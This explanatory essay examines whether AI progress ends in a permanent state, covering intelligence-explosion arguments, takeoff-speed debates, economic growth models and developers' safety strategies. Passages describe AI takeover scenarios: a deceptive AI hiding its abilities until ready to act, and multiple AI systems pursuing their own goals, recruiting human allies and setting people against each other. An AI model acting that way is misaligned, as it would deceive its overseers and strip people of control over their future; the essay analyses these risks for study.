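# Does AI development end in a final state? The dispute between terminal outcomes and continuous progress

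## What a final state of AI development would be

Forecasts of advanced artificial intelligence differ on how fast it will develop and on whether that development has an end. Some describe a one-time transition that permanently settles the future, in which one country or machine comes to dominate, humanity dies out, or a set of values becomes fixed. Others describe a process with no last stage, in which capabilities, institutions and dangers keep changing and people must keep responding. Much practical advice depends on which is right. Someone who expects one decisive moment will try to prepare for it, while someone who expects none will put more effort into institutions that notice and repair mistakes.

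Two imaginary versions of the same decade show the difference.

In the first scenario, AI systems improve at a familiar pace for several years. Then one laboratory lets its systems take over the research on their successors, and within months it has systems that no rival or government can match. Whoever controls these systems decides what happens from then on, or the systems themselves decide if nobody controls them.

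In the second scenario, the same systems appear in the same laboratory, and research speeds up there too. Rivals follow a few months behind. Hospitals, courts, power companies and armies adopt the new systems at different speeds, and some do so badly. Serious accidents happen, and new rules follow each one. By the end of the decade, machines do most of the work that people did at its start, though nobody can say which day the change happened, and the next systems are already on their way.

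### Good, Vinge and the last invention

Both versions use the same few terms. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all the cognitive work people can do. Superintelligence is AI much better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. Some writers instead use the word for the period in which AI's effects on the world go from modest to transformative. Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is AI doing the research that makes the next AI better, which then does that research faster.

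The statistician I. J. Good gave the classic argument for such a loop in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Suppose a machine far surpasses every person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine could design a better one, and that one a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" and concluded that the first such machine is "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it is docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. Later quotations sometimes omit this condition.

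In Good's argument, human invention ends but machines go on designing machines, on principles he declined to guess. His famous "last invention" is therefore the last for humans, and the technology itself has no last stage.

The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge, in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), thought Good had missed the disturbing part, which was that such a machine would not remain anyone's tool. He expected greater-than-human intelligence to arrive between 2005 and 2030, and the human era to end shortly afterwards. By "singularity" he meant a point "where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". This describes a limit on what people can foresee and leaves open whether the world beyond it is settled or in constant upheaval. Vinge did expect a standstill if the singularity failed to happen, because computers never woke up and hardware stopped improving.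 That future would be a golden age, but also "an end of progress".

Neither man showed that the loop would lead to an intelligence explosion. The philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote in *The Future of Humanity* (2009) that an explosion requires intelligence to grow faster than the difficulty of the next improvement, for long enough to transform the world. Improvements get harder because researchers, human or artificial, tend to make the easiest ones first. If intelligence doesn't outpace that difficulty for long enough, the feedback loop speeds up progress for a while and then weakens.

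### What would make a state final

A final state is a condition that the world never leaves once it enters, or leaves so rarely that planners can ignore the possibility. Probability theory has a strict version called an absorbing state. Once a process that moves at random between states enters an absorbing state, the probability that it stays there is exactly 1. This definition only rules out leaving, so a process can enter an absorbing state suddenly or through many small steps.

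Extinction is the clearest example of a final state, because it removes everyone who might have undone it. As Bostrom put it, "If humanity goes extinct, it stays extinct." But *Long-Term Trajectories of Human Civilization* (Baum, Armstrong and colleagues, 2019) mentions in a footnote that advanced synthetic biology might recreate a viable human population after an extinction. Something would have to survive to do this, so the possibility gives little comfort, but it does show how hard it is to establish that an outcome could never be reversed.

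Other candidates are weaker. Bostrom sorted humanity's long-run futures into four families:

- Extinction. The cumulative probability can only rise with time.
- Recurrent collapse, in which civilization falls and recovers over and over. This needs a cause strong enough to bring down every civilization and never strong enough to kill off the species.
- Plateau, in which development levels off, near today's level or somewhat above it, and stays there.
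- Posthumanity, in which technological or economic development changes the human condition radically, whether by an abrupt singularity or a slow climb.

Only the first, extinction, is permanent by its nature. Recurrent collapse eventually ends if each cycle has a steady chance of breaking the pattern. If that chance is one in a hundred, the probability that the pattern lasts 500 cycles is below 1 percent. A plateau could last longer, for instance under a very stable political system with great powers of surveillance (an early sketch of what later writers call lock-in). Most stories of successful AI belong to the fourth family, posthumanity. Bostrom allowed that a posthuman civilization might later return to a human condition, though he thought the yearly chance of this might shrink over time.

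He also gave an argument that seems to favour final states in general. A closed system with a finite number of possible states must either settle into one of them for ever or start repeating itself. Taken literally, this rules out endless novelty in any finite world. It has almost no bearing on planning, because humanity is far too young to have run through its possible conditions, and the argument doesn't establish when novelty would stop.

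Baum and colleagues classified civilization's long-term trajectories, rather than its end states, into four types: status quo, catastrophe, technological transformation, and astronomical, in which civilization spreads beyond Earth. One history can include several of these, such as a catastrophe followed by a recovery of farming and industry and then a technological transformation. They judged the status quo unlikely to last, if only because the Sun will make Earth uninhabitable in a few hundred million to a few billion years, and they expected some major transformation much sooner. This is a good reason to think that present conditions are temporary, but not that whatever replaces them will be permanent.

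### Jump, victory and permanence

The first imaginary decade combines answers to three separate questions: whether the change comes as a jump, whether one side gains what the literature calls a decisive strategic advantage (a lead large enough to dominate the world), and whether the result is permanent. A reader who accepts one of these answers easily accepts the other two as well.

| Course of events | Jump? | Decisive winner? | Permanent? |
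| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One AI project leaps ahead, takes control and never loses it | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A sudden catastrophe destroys civilization, and the survivors rebuild it | Yes | No | No |
| One state outgrows the others year by year, dominates them, and later declines | No | Yes | No |
| People hand decisions to AI systems bit by bit, until they cannot take them back | No | No | Yes |
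| AI improves along earlier trends, and societies correct their errors as they go | No | No | No |

The second row is a sudden change that is later reversed. Baum and colleagues spent much of their paper on how recovery might happen, including whether enough survivors would live near one another to sustain a population, whether libraries and seed stocks would outlast the disaster, and how soon farming would return. They are uncertain about nearly every step, but they see a path to recovery in many cases. Bostrom found it hard to think of a plausible collapse that humans survive but can never rebuild from.

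The fourth row is the opposite case, and people who associate danger with drama tend to overlook it. Bostrom borrowed the term "creeping normalcy" from the geographer Jared Diamond for a bad trend concealed by ordinary fluctuations. People accept in small steps an outcome they would have fought had it arrived all at once. Baum and colleagues remarked that slow catastrophes leave more time to adapt, but the conditions they create may also last longer. A smooth path can therefore make a permanent loss more likely if the smoothness keeps people from resisting.

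Evidence about one of the three answers still bears on the others. Katja Grace's *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, published by AI Impacts, notes that a decisive strategic advantage, or a single all-important moment of deployment, arguably requires a large jump in progress. If that is right, the case for planning around either one is only as strong as the case for a jump. A jump may not be necessary, though, because a project with a lead of a few months might gain a great deal from it if progress were smooth but very steep.

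### Continuous, slow and gradual

Grace's page, first published in 2018, also defines a jump, or discontinuity, as an advance that pushes some measure of progress well above the level expected from past trends. Its size is the number of years the same improvement would have taken at the earlier rate. If a score has been rising by ten points a year and one new system adds sixty, the jump is about six years. Her example is computer chess, where a record of the programs' strength shows a discontinuity of just over five years in 2007.

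The measure excludes first appearances, such as the number of scooters of a given brand going from zero to one on the first day of production, because these count as infinitely many years of progress but are of no interest. AI Impacts found that other jumps of more than about ten years were rare on measures people care about, and had verified around five. Grace then reviewed the arguments that AGI would be an exception, found none convincing, and called the question open. The page dates from February 2018 and was last updated in May 2020, so it is evidence about technology in general and the older arguments, but does not cover AI progress since then.

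Continuous progress is progress without large jumps from the earlier trend. *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff*, a post that collects about a dozen rival meanings of "takeoff", reaches this definition by inverting Grace's. Progress can be continuous in this sense and still be fast.

Yet "slow takeoff" became a common name for it, largely through the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* reports that Christiano counts a takeoff as slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within one year. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19 percent a year. The world economy that Bostrom described in 2009 doubled about every 20 years, which means average growth of roughly 3.5 percent a year. Growth in a "slow" takeoff would therefore be more than five times as fast during the four-year doubling, and would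 then speed up further until output doubled within a single year.

A smooth takeoff may even finish sooner than a sharp one, as the post *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* argues with only weak confidence. On a smooth path, AI helps to build better AI throughout. On a sharp path, nobody seriously applies AI to AI development until near the end, so most of the progress happens at human speed. One reply to the post adds that the final stretch of a smooth path could also be short. If superintelligence takes only about three times as much computation as the first AI to transform the economy, developers who keep scaling up their computers could get from one to the other in a year, without any sudden jump in progress.

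"Gradual" misleads for a similar reason, because progress can be continuous and still very fast. Grace pointed out that even in an intelligence explosion, if each step is only a little quicker than the last, there is strictly no discontinuity, but people living through it might not be able to tell.

All these terms depend on which trend somebody chooses. Technology advanced much faster between 1800 and 1900 than between 1700 and 1800, so a forecaster who extrapolated from the eighteenth century would have missed the industrial revolution. Baum and colleagues distinguish continuity in the state of civilization, in the rate at which that state changes, and in the way the rate itself changes. An acceleration can break continuity in the rate while preserving continuity in the way the rate changes. Someone who calls AI progress continuous is therefore describing how predictable it is, given a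 well-chosen trend, and saying very little about how long people will have to react.

### What it takes to show that something is permanent

Permanence is the hardest of the three claims to support, because no observation on any one date can establish it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, October 2026) builds much of its analysis around this problem. It treats existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential, as a family of endpoints: extinction, irreversible collapse of civilization, and permanent disempowerment, in which people live on, perhaps comfortably, but have lost any meaningful influence over civilization's future.

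Sienicki and Sienicki describe the world at a given moment using three quantities: biological survival, the capacity of civilization, and human agency. Their central point is that measuring these quantities cannot establish whether a loss is irreversible. For example, AI systems might make nearly every important decision in two societies, only one of which has kept people who could do the work, alternative systems to switch to, and courts that can order the switch. Agency may be equally low in both today, but only the society with these safeguards could recover. Waiting doesn't settle the question either. If a society has not recovered by some date, Sienicki and Sienicki would have an analyst report exactly that, and separately explain why recovery will stay out of reach.

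They split the probability of an existential outcome in two. Let C be a civilization-scale catastrophe caused by AI, E an existential outcome, and Q the probability of avoiding every such outcome once C has happened. Then

P(E) = P(C) × (1 − Q) + P(E without C).

To use invented figures, if the chance of catastrophe is 10 percent and the chance of recovering from it is 90 percent, the first term is 1 percent. The second term covers permanent losses that happen without a catastrophe first. Anyone who pictures the end as an event will leave this term out, in effect setting it to zero. The paper gives no estimate for either term.

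Smooth development can contribute to both. Sienicki and Sienicki define a gap between what AI systems can do and what institutions can control. The gap widens whenever capability grows faster than control, even if neither jumps. They caution that a widening gap may still leave a safe margin and that a constant one may already be dangerous. Capability and control also have no agreed units, so the formula can help organize questions but cannot yet be used to answer them.

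A point of no return is the time after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome. It need not coincide with the final state or with any visible event. Sienicki and Sienicki sketch a slow route to disempowerment in which people first transfer authority to AI systems, then lose meaningful agency, and then lose any realistic means of regaining it. The point of no return comes at the last of these steps, when economic output, population and the daily running of government might all be the same as they were the week before.

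## Could one AI project outgrow the rest of the world? Yudkowsky, Bostrom and Hanson

In late 2008, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson spent several weeks arguing about whether one AI project could start small and overtake the rest of the world. Yudkowsky thought it could, in a few hours to a few years. Hanson expected AI to change the world as farming and industry had, through many inventions by many people over decades. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, by a blogger who followed the exchange at the time, summarizes Hanson's view as "there's no single moment when 'industrialization happened'".

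### Yudkowsky's local explosion

Yudkowsky observed that people's tools, libraries and laboratories have improved while their brains have stayed much the same. An AI that improves itself also gets better at making improvements, so each gain speeds up later ones. In his 2008 essay *Recursive Self-Improvement*, he argued that this loop should either stall or accelerate rapidly. For it to progress slowly enough for human institutions to keep up, the returns on each improvement would have to fall at almost exactly the right rate, and he saw no reason why they would.

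To illustrate, suppose each improvement makes r further improvements possible. If r is 0.9, one initial improvement leads to a total of ten, and then progress stops. If r is 1.1, the fiftieth round alone brings more than a hundred improvements, and the number keeps growing. Progress stays steady for long only if r is very close to 1. But this toy calculation leaves out how long each round takes. If every round needs new chips or months of experiments, even a runaway process can take years.

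Yudkowsky answered that faster minds would shorten the rounds. In a 2013 paper, *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, he imagined minds running a million times as fast as a human brain. They would do a year of thinking in 31 seconds, and cover the time from the birth of Socrates to the death of Turing in about 21 hours. It would be strange if they still needed a year and a half to design the next generation of chips. But they would probably need more than a millionth of that time because, as Astral Codex Ten notes, inputs other than thought would limit the pace.

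So far this is an argument for an explosion somewhere, but Yudkowsky needed further reasons to think it would be local, happening inside one project and leaving the others behind. One was that two AIs with different designs couldn't easily share what they had learned, so an improvement in one would do little for the other. Another was that an AI could expand by running on more computers, without waiting for an economy of suppliers and customers to grow around it. The first reason looks weaker if rival projects build similar systems, because a good idea then works for all of them.

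Yudkowsky has kept his main conclusion. In *The Problem*, a statement he co-wrote for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) expect AI with human-level generality to lead quickly to superintelligence, and they expect human extinction if anyone builds superintelligence with methods like today's. Their evidence includes the board game Go, where AI went in about a year from never beating the weakest human professionals to never losing to the best. This shows that AI progress needn't stop at human level. But a Go program can play millions of games against itself and get an exact score for each, and an AI can't learn to run an army or a chip factory that way.

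### Bostrom's steps from speed to domination

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) turned the idea into a chain of steps, any of which could fail.

The argument begins with how fast a system's intelligence grows. Bostrom expressed this rate as the effort going into improving the system (optimization power) divided by the system's resistance to improvement (recalcitrance). At first people supply most of the effort. Past a certain point the system supplies most of it, so the effort grows as the system improves. The resistance depends on how fast the returns to AI research diminish, which remains in dispute.

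He then compared the length of the takeoff with the gap between the leading project and the next one. In AI Impacts' summary of his categories, a fast takeoff lasts minutes to days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. If the runner-up is six months behind and the takeoff lasts three days, the leader finishes before the runner-up starts. But if it lasts thirty years, the leader is only one sixtieth of the way through when the runner-up starts, and other projects probably follow soon after. A takeoff of about a year might or might not let one project outgrow the rest.

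A leader that gets far enough ahead has a decisive strategic advantage, which *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* roughly equates with the ability to "take over the world".

The last step depends on whether the leading project chooses to use such an advantage. If it uses it to suppress all competitors, the result is a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. A singleton could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship or a ruling AI. Bostrom's test case was the American monopoly on nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, which the United States did not use to take over the world. He suggested that human leaders hold back because they fear the gamble, doubt that their advantage is as large as it looks, or cannot get their own side to act together. An AI might have none of these inhibitions, so he thought it more likely to use its advantage.

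The United States did not use its nuclear monopoly in the 1940s to attack the Soviet Union, though the mathematician John von Neumann favoured doing so, as Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* recalls. The same essay imagines the United States on course to reach superintelligence three months before China. If both governments understood what that meant, China might consider striking American data centres before the United States could use its lead. Bostrom argues from the leader's advantage to the leader's choice, but the followers can also choose to act, and they have reason to do so before the leader does.

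None of these steps shows that a singleton, once formed, would last for ever.

### Hanson's growth eras

For evidence, Hanson (1998) turned to economic history. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, he fitted curves to 54 estimates of world product, the market value of everything people produce, spanning the past two million years. Nobody has direct measurements for most of that time, so the older figures are inferred from population, assuming that people lived near subsistence. The numbers below come from his May 2000 revision.

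He found that a few eras of exponential growth describe the series well. Within each era the economy doubles at a roughly constant pace, and it grows more than a hundred times faster than in the era before. For comparison, he added the growth of the largest animal brains before any human economy existed.

| Era | Begins to dominate | Doubling time | Speed-up over the previous era |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
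| Animal brains | 550 million BC | 34 million years | |
| Foraging | 2 million BC | 224,000 years | about 150 times |
| Farming | about 4900 BC | 909 years | about 250 times |
| Industry | 2020 | 6.3 years | about 140 times |

The date for industry looks odd because the model treats the industrial revolution as a very gradual change and counts the new era as dominant only once it contributes more than the old one. In a plainer account, *The Next Really Big Enormous Thing*, Hanson wrote that the economy had been doubling about every fifteen years and was slowly approaching a true industrial doubling time of about six years.

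Hanson projected the next era by assuming that the next speed-up would resemble an earlier one. Dividing the industrial doubling time of 6.3 years (about 329 weeks) by each of the three past speed-ups gives new doubling times of 1.3, 2.1 and 2.3 weeks. In his illustration, a new era with the longest of these doubling times first becomes noticeable in 2041. By 2047 the economy has grown by a larger factor than it did between two million BC and 2040.

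Three speed-ups are a tiny sample, and one of them compares brains with economies. The projection also depends heavily on the choice of curve. A second model in the same paper, which adds four exponentials together, fits the data almost as well (an average error of 1.8 percent against 1.7). It projects a next doubling time of anywhere from 0.05 years, or under three weeks, to four years, and dates the change anywhere from 1963, decades before he wrote, to 2162. The May 2000 text concludes that the world "will likely see" a dramatic change within a century, while the wording quoted in Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* is only "could see".

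Hanson checked his preferred model by using only data up to 1900. It gave an industrial doubling time of 6.4 years, compared with 6.3 from the full series. The estimated date of the transition moved from 2060 to 2020, and he concluded that the model was better at estimating speeds than dates. But the agreement on speed is less impressive than it looks, because both figures are estimates of a growth rate that nobody has observed.

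In Hanson's preferred model, growth in 2020 should have been halfway between the farming rate and the industrial rate, with the economy doubling about every 12 or 13 years. *Hyperbolic growth*, a post by Paul Christiano, lists a doubling that took 15 years and ended in 1975, one that took 20 years and ended in 1995, and a later one that took more than 20 years. The economy has moved away from the rate that Hanson expected it to approach. This doesn't rule out a faster era, but it weakens the case for his doubling time of two weeks, which he obtained by dividing that rate.

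He knew that such curves could mislead. His paper cites a model that Heinz von Foerster and colleagues published in 1960, in which the human population becomes infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026, a date that has now passed.

Hanson's scheme doesn't require the next era to be the last. Each era began inside the one before it, perhaps once the economy was large or dense enough to support a faster way of growing, and this could happen again. An era of twenty doublings, more than in any he had found in the economic record, would last forty years even if each doubling took two years, and only forty weeks if each took two weeks. He did expect the acceleration to end, because growth at such rates would very likely meet fundamental physical limits within a few decades at most. Those limits would cap how fast the economy can grow, but they wouldn't determine who governs or whether anyone could replace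 them.

### Why Hanson expected the gains to spread

Some activities in any economy grow much faster than the whole. Hanson observed that they nearly always slow down, because they are limited by the size of the rest of the economy. A firm that doubles every month soon needs more customers, electricity and raw materials than the rest of the world can supply at that pace. On rare occasions, a fast-growing activity changes the rest of the economy too, and the whole economy grows faster.

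In the 2008 debate, Hanson also argued that useful intelligence consisted of many separate pieces of knowledge and skill, with few grand insights to be had. He therefore expected teams that bought, sold and borrowed these pieces to do better than a team that tried to make them all itself.

Hanson's own growth model estimates how far each new way of growing replaced the old one and how far it complemented it. Industry mostly complemented farming, since better farm technology freed workers for factories and factories made better farm tools. Farming mostly replaced hunting, because both needed the same land. Many separate groups took up farming and none of them ruled the world, but those who went on hunting did badly. Gains from AI could likewise spread across many AI systems and their owners, with no single winner, while people whose labour the machines replace get little.

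### What a three-month lead is worth

Suppose two projects follow the same smooth growth curve, one of them three months behind the other. The leader's advantage is then

2^(lead ÷ doubling time).

| Doubling time | Doublings in three months | Leader's advantage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20 years | 0.0125 | 1.01 times |
| 12 months | 0.25 | 1.19 times |
| 1 month | 3 | 8 times |
| 2.3 weeks (Hanson's longest estimate) | 5.7 | about 50 times |
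| 1 week | 13 | about 8,000 times |

Growth is smooth in every row. A three-month lead is barely measurable at the pace of today's world economy, but it could be overwhelming if the economy doubled every week. Smooth growth therefore does not settle who wins. Hanson's projection would make a short lead very valuable, even though he used it to support a scenario in which nobody takes over.

The formula assumes that the lead stays at three months while everything else speeds up. If rivals also learn and copy faster, the lead may shrink along with the doubling time. If a follower is always a quarter of a doubling behind, the leader's advantage stays at 1.19 times, whether a doubling takes a year or a week. Much of the dispute is about which of these assumptions is closer to the truth, and that doesn't depend on how smooth the curve is.

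Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who later co-wrote the AI 2027 scenario, argued in 2019 that a smooth takeoff could still produce a decisive winner. AI Impacts' *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* also sets out the view he was attacking, in which growth resembles the Industrial Revolution, many factions share in it through trade and theft, and coalitions form against whoever is ahead. He explained in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* that he had decided a few months later that one of his key arguments had an important flaw, and he offered an improved version. The arithmetic above doesn't depend on his argument, but it doesn't establish his conclusion either, because it leaves out nearly everything the opposing view relies on.

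Theft makes the largest difference. At one doubling a week, a thirteen-week lead is an 8,000-fold advantage. If the follower steals the leader's latest system and cuts the lead to two weeks, the advantage falls to fourfold. Ordinary copying also narrows the lead, but more slowly, because a rival that learns only which approach succeeded can still skip the ones that failed.

A leader that sells access to its systems helps everyone else grow, while one that keeps them to itself gives up income, and perhaps chips and electricity that it needs. Coalitions matter most when growth is moderate. With a doubling time of one month, eight followers of equal size match the leader if they can pool their strength, but with a doubling time of one week it would take about 8,000.

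Outgrowing a rival is also much easier than outgrowing the world. A project that begins with one ten-thousandth of world output would need a little over thirteen doublings to match the rest of the world, even if everyone else stood still. If everyone else grew at the same rate, its share would never change. To dominate by growth alone, a project must grow faster than the rest of the world for long enough, and it won't do so just by starting earlier on the same growth curve.

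A leading project also faces physical limits, because it can turn a lead in software into factories and weapons only as fast as someone can build them. In *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, Cotra (2026) proposes measuring takeoff by the speed of progress in fields such as batteries, robotics and industrial chemistry. She asks how many years of progress, at the old human pace, these fields would make in one calendar year if AI could do all the intellectual work of their scientists and engineers in 2028. She suspects that many people who worry little about AI expect AGI soon but think it will affect the physical world very slowly.

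### Christiano's smooth takeoff

Hanson expected the first human-level AIs to be uploaded human brains, but machine learning has advanced much faster than brain uploading. Christiano, now the leading gradualist, doesn't rely on that assumption. In *Takeoff Speeds* (2018), he argued that incredibly powerful AI would follow merely very powerful AI, probably by years. His reason was that before somebody builds an impressive machine, somebody could usually have built a slightly less impressive one, which would already be valuable enough to change the economy.

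His test for a slow takeoff, a four-year doubling of world output before the first one-year doubling, can also be applied to the past using longer periods. AI Impacts looked for times when output doubled without first having doubled over a period four times as long. They found one between 4000 and 3000 BC, and most likely another between 10,000 and 4000 BC. The industrial revolution was gradual by this standard, but the arrival of farming was not, which matches what Hanson found with a different method. So the pattern has at least one exception, although the population figures for that period are poor.

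Christiano accepted that AI would speed up AI research and that this would lead to runaway growth, but he denied that it implied a jump. He wrote that AI will be "mediocre at self-improvement" before it is great at it, and that the mediocre AI will already have sped up progress.

In a long exchange with Christiano in 2021, Yudkowsky used the example of chimpanzees and humans. According to Astral Codex Ten, the number of neurons roughly quadrupled between rhesus monkeys and chimpanzees, with unremarkable results, and roughly quadrupled again between chimpanzees and humans, who went on to build spaceships. Christiano replied that evolution had not been selecting chimpanzees for science or technology, so a small change could release abilities that evolution had neglected. He argued that AI companies do select for usefulness and would already have made any cheap change that multiplied it. Yudkowsky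 granted part of this but denied that it made smooth progress likely.

He also argued that smooth progress might look sudden to the people living through it. Regulators could keep early systems out of the economy, and a deceptive AI could hide its abilities until it was ready to act. Economic output would then rise at its usual rate until shortly before the disaster. This argument is hard to test, because we would expect the economy to look ordinary whether he is right or wrong.

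Both men saw that the speed of takeoff matters in practice. Years of visible warning would give people time to test weaker systems and governments time to act. Yudkowsky thought the safety work would have to be right at the first attempt if takeoff were sudden. But a gradual takeoff can still be very short. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* describes a model by the researcher Tom Davidson in which AI goes from being able to do 20 percent of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them in about three years, and becomes significantly superhuman within another year.

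### What Christiano changed his mind about by November 2026

Christiano gave three public lectures in Toronto from 9 to 11 November 2026, shortly after joining the board of the OpenAI Foundation. He warned of "a high risk of an AI takeover" within three years, and called this his most important sentence (Wells, 2026, *Driverless*). He put the chance at "something like a coin flip" if development continued as fast as possible, and saw meaningful risk within six to twelve months.

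A few days later, speaking as a private citizen, he repeated the warning to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) in *Paul Christiano*. He said the risk of a takeover over the next year was "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk", and significantly higher if developers went ahead at full speed without precautions. He gave "maybe a 1/3 chance" of superintelligence within one year if nobody slowed down. A steady 10 percent a year would add up to about 27 percent over three years, so his coin-flip estimate reflects both the assumption of full speed and his view that much of the risk comes later.

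His timing has changed a lot since 2023, when he told the same interviewer that very powerful AI had a 15 percent chance of arriving by 2030 and a 40 percent chance by 2040. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he pointed to hundreds of mathematical results from OpenAI and Anthropic systems in about a month, and to a finding about Anthropic by METR, which evaluates AI systems. METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with 1.3 to 3 times plausible, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, including Kokotajlo, also shortened their forecasts in response in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026).

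Christiano's account of the mechanism has hardly changed. He told Patel that his main short-term worry was the automation of AI development, which rapidly increases the quantity and quality of the labour going into AI research. This is the runaway growth he had accepted in 2018, but sooner. METR's estimate of a doubled pace also fits his older prediction that mediocre self-improvement would come first, since doubling is an acceleration but still far from an explosion. He said he was generally happy with many of his past AI predictions. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, thought that apart from the timing, Christiano might have described much the same world in 2016.

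The new timing makes Christiano's old economic test for a slow takeoff harder to meet. World output now doubles about every 25 years. If superintelligence arrived in 2027 and output doubled within a year soon afterwards, there would be no time for a separate four-year doubling first. By his 2018 definition this would be a fast takeoff, even if every step in the laboratory had been continuous. He had never excluded a fast takeoff, and by 2021 he gave it about one chance in three. In 2026 he told Patel there was "very little chance" that the transition would look smooth.

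He has not adopted Yudkowsky's picture of one project pulling away from the world either. He describes a takeover by multiple AI systems that pursue their own goals and that people can no longer stop. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) reports that in his second lecture he said such systems could recruit human allies and set people with conflicting goals against each other. The public might be unable to tell whether an AI, a government or a company was responsible. Human rivalry, which keeps any one party from dominating in Hanson's scenario, would help the AI systems in this one. Christiano called a takeover "sort of the end of human sovereignty" and told Patel that "it would be hard for humanity to recover", though not that recovery would be impossible.

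Others who study the same evidence are less alarmed about the timing. Later in November, *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) brought together Kokotajlo and the researcher Ege Erdil. Kokotajlo saw an over 50 percent chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that would produce AIs more competent than any human expert. Erdil put the chance at around 20 percent, and his median date for full automation was 2040. They agreed that the gap between their estimates was not huge and that a serious plan was needed either way.

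Christiano's own proposal depends on how useful a lead is. He wants developers to stop improving their training algorithms until they can protect them, which he told Patel could take six to twelve months. According to Constantin, he said that "extremely unsophisticated actors" had recently got inside the systems of both OpenAI and Anthropic, with enough access to extract most of their algorithmic work. A company three months ahead could in principle use that time for safety work, but if a rival can steal its algorithms, slowing down would only give the rival the lead.

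## OpenAI's move from one decisive moment to a series of systems

OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, once expected AGI to arrive in a single decisive moment, when its systems would go from solving toy problems to changing the world. In its 2025 statement *How we think about safety and alignment*, the company said it instead expected the first AGI to be "just one point" in a series of increasingly useful systems.

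Each picture suggests a different way to stay safe. If one moment decides everything, developers can only practise for it, by treating today's weak systems with far more caution than they seem to need. If progress is continuous, developers should release the current system, watch what people do with it, and correct what goes wrong, because this teaches them how to make the next one safe. OpenAI calls this iterative deployment and concludes that in the continuous world "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". The company adds that iterative deployment also gives society time to adapt.

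In 2019 OpenAI at first withheld GPT-2, a program that wrote passable paragraphs, because it feared malicious uses. People who expect one decisive moment see this as a useful rehearsal for a company that might one day have to hold back something dangerous. Those who expect a series of systems think it delayed the discovery of how people misuse such programs, at a time when misuse could do little damage.

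ChatGPT, released in 2022, divided people the other way. OpenAI compares it to a Rorschach test, in which people see in an inkblot what they already had in mind. Those who expected continuous progress saw a chance to learn, and those who expected a jump saw a setback for safety. OpenAI's statement doesn't explain the second group's view, but a possible reason is that a popular product draws money and rivals into the field and may teach nothing about the one system they think will matter. What happened afterwards can't show which group was right, because both expected the world to survive a weak chatbot.

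The company also declined to plan by "working backward from hypothetical end states", preferring to take small steps and to measure and test continuously. This is a choice of method, and OpenAI doesn't deny that end states exist. The same statement lists an "irrecoverable loss of human thriving" among the possible harms and warns that authoritarian governments could pull ahead of democracies by making better use of AGI. Of the three claims that make up the picture of a final transition, OpenAI rejects only the jump and leaves open both a decisive winner and a permanent loss.

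OpenAI foresaw that some systems' risks would outweigh their benefits. It said it might test these systems in secure settings, limit them to trusted users, or release only the tools and technologies the systems had developed. It also called lessons from earlier models "useful but not definitive" for later ones. These reservations are sensible, but they weaken the case for learning from deployment where the stakes are highest, because the public would not get to use the most dangerous systems.

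### Continuous progress can leave no time to learn

*A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"* complains that OpenAI never explained what it meant by "continuous" or why its view had changed. The piece is part of a Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) series in which each author speaks only for themselves. OpenAI also wrote that AGI's transformative effects will begin within a few years, and that the world after AGI will probably differ more from today's world than today's does from that of the 1500s. Continuity might make such an upheaval predictable, but it wouldn't make it manageable. The author suspects that OpenAI was using "continuous" to mean "slow and gradual", which OpenAI's own forecast contradicts.

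The MIRI author slightly overstates that forecast by reading it as centuries of change compressed into a few years. OpenAI had dated only the beginning of the change. The objection still holds, because learning from one system before building the next takes time, and a smooth trend doesn't guarantee that developers will have it.

Suppose developers need six months with each system to find its important failures, but the interval between systems halves each time, from six months to three months to six weeks and so on. Even if every system were the same modest step beyond its predecessor, the endless sequence would fit into a year, and only the first system would get six months of study before the next one arrived.

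Google DeepMind avoided this ambiguity in its own safety plan. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan et al., 2025) assumes "approximate continuity", meaning that general AI capabilities rise fairly smoothly with the computation, data and research effort that go into them. It makes no assumption about how fast they rise over calendar time. If AI systems take over the research, research effort can surge, and capabilities can jump from one month to the next while still rising smoothly relative to effort.

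They describe this possibility with a standard model from growth economics. Let A stand for the efficiency of AI software and I for the research effort going into it. Then

(1/A) × dA/dt = θ × A^(−β) × I^λ

Here θ is a constant, β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find, and λ measures how much extra effort helps. If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of computers, effort grows in proportion to A. Progress then accelerates if the ratio r = λ/β is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1.

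For example, when β is 1 and r is 0.83, each doubling of efficiency takes about an eighth longer than the one before. If r is 1.2 instead, each doubling takes about an eighth less time, and efficiency in the equation becomes infinite in under eight times the length of the first doubling, though physical limits would stop any real process before then.

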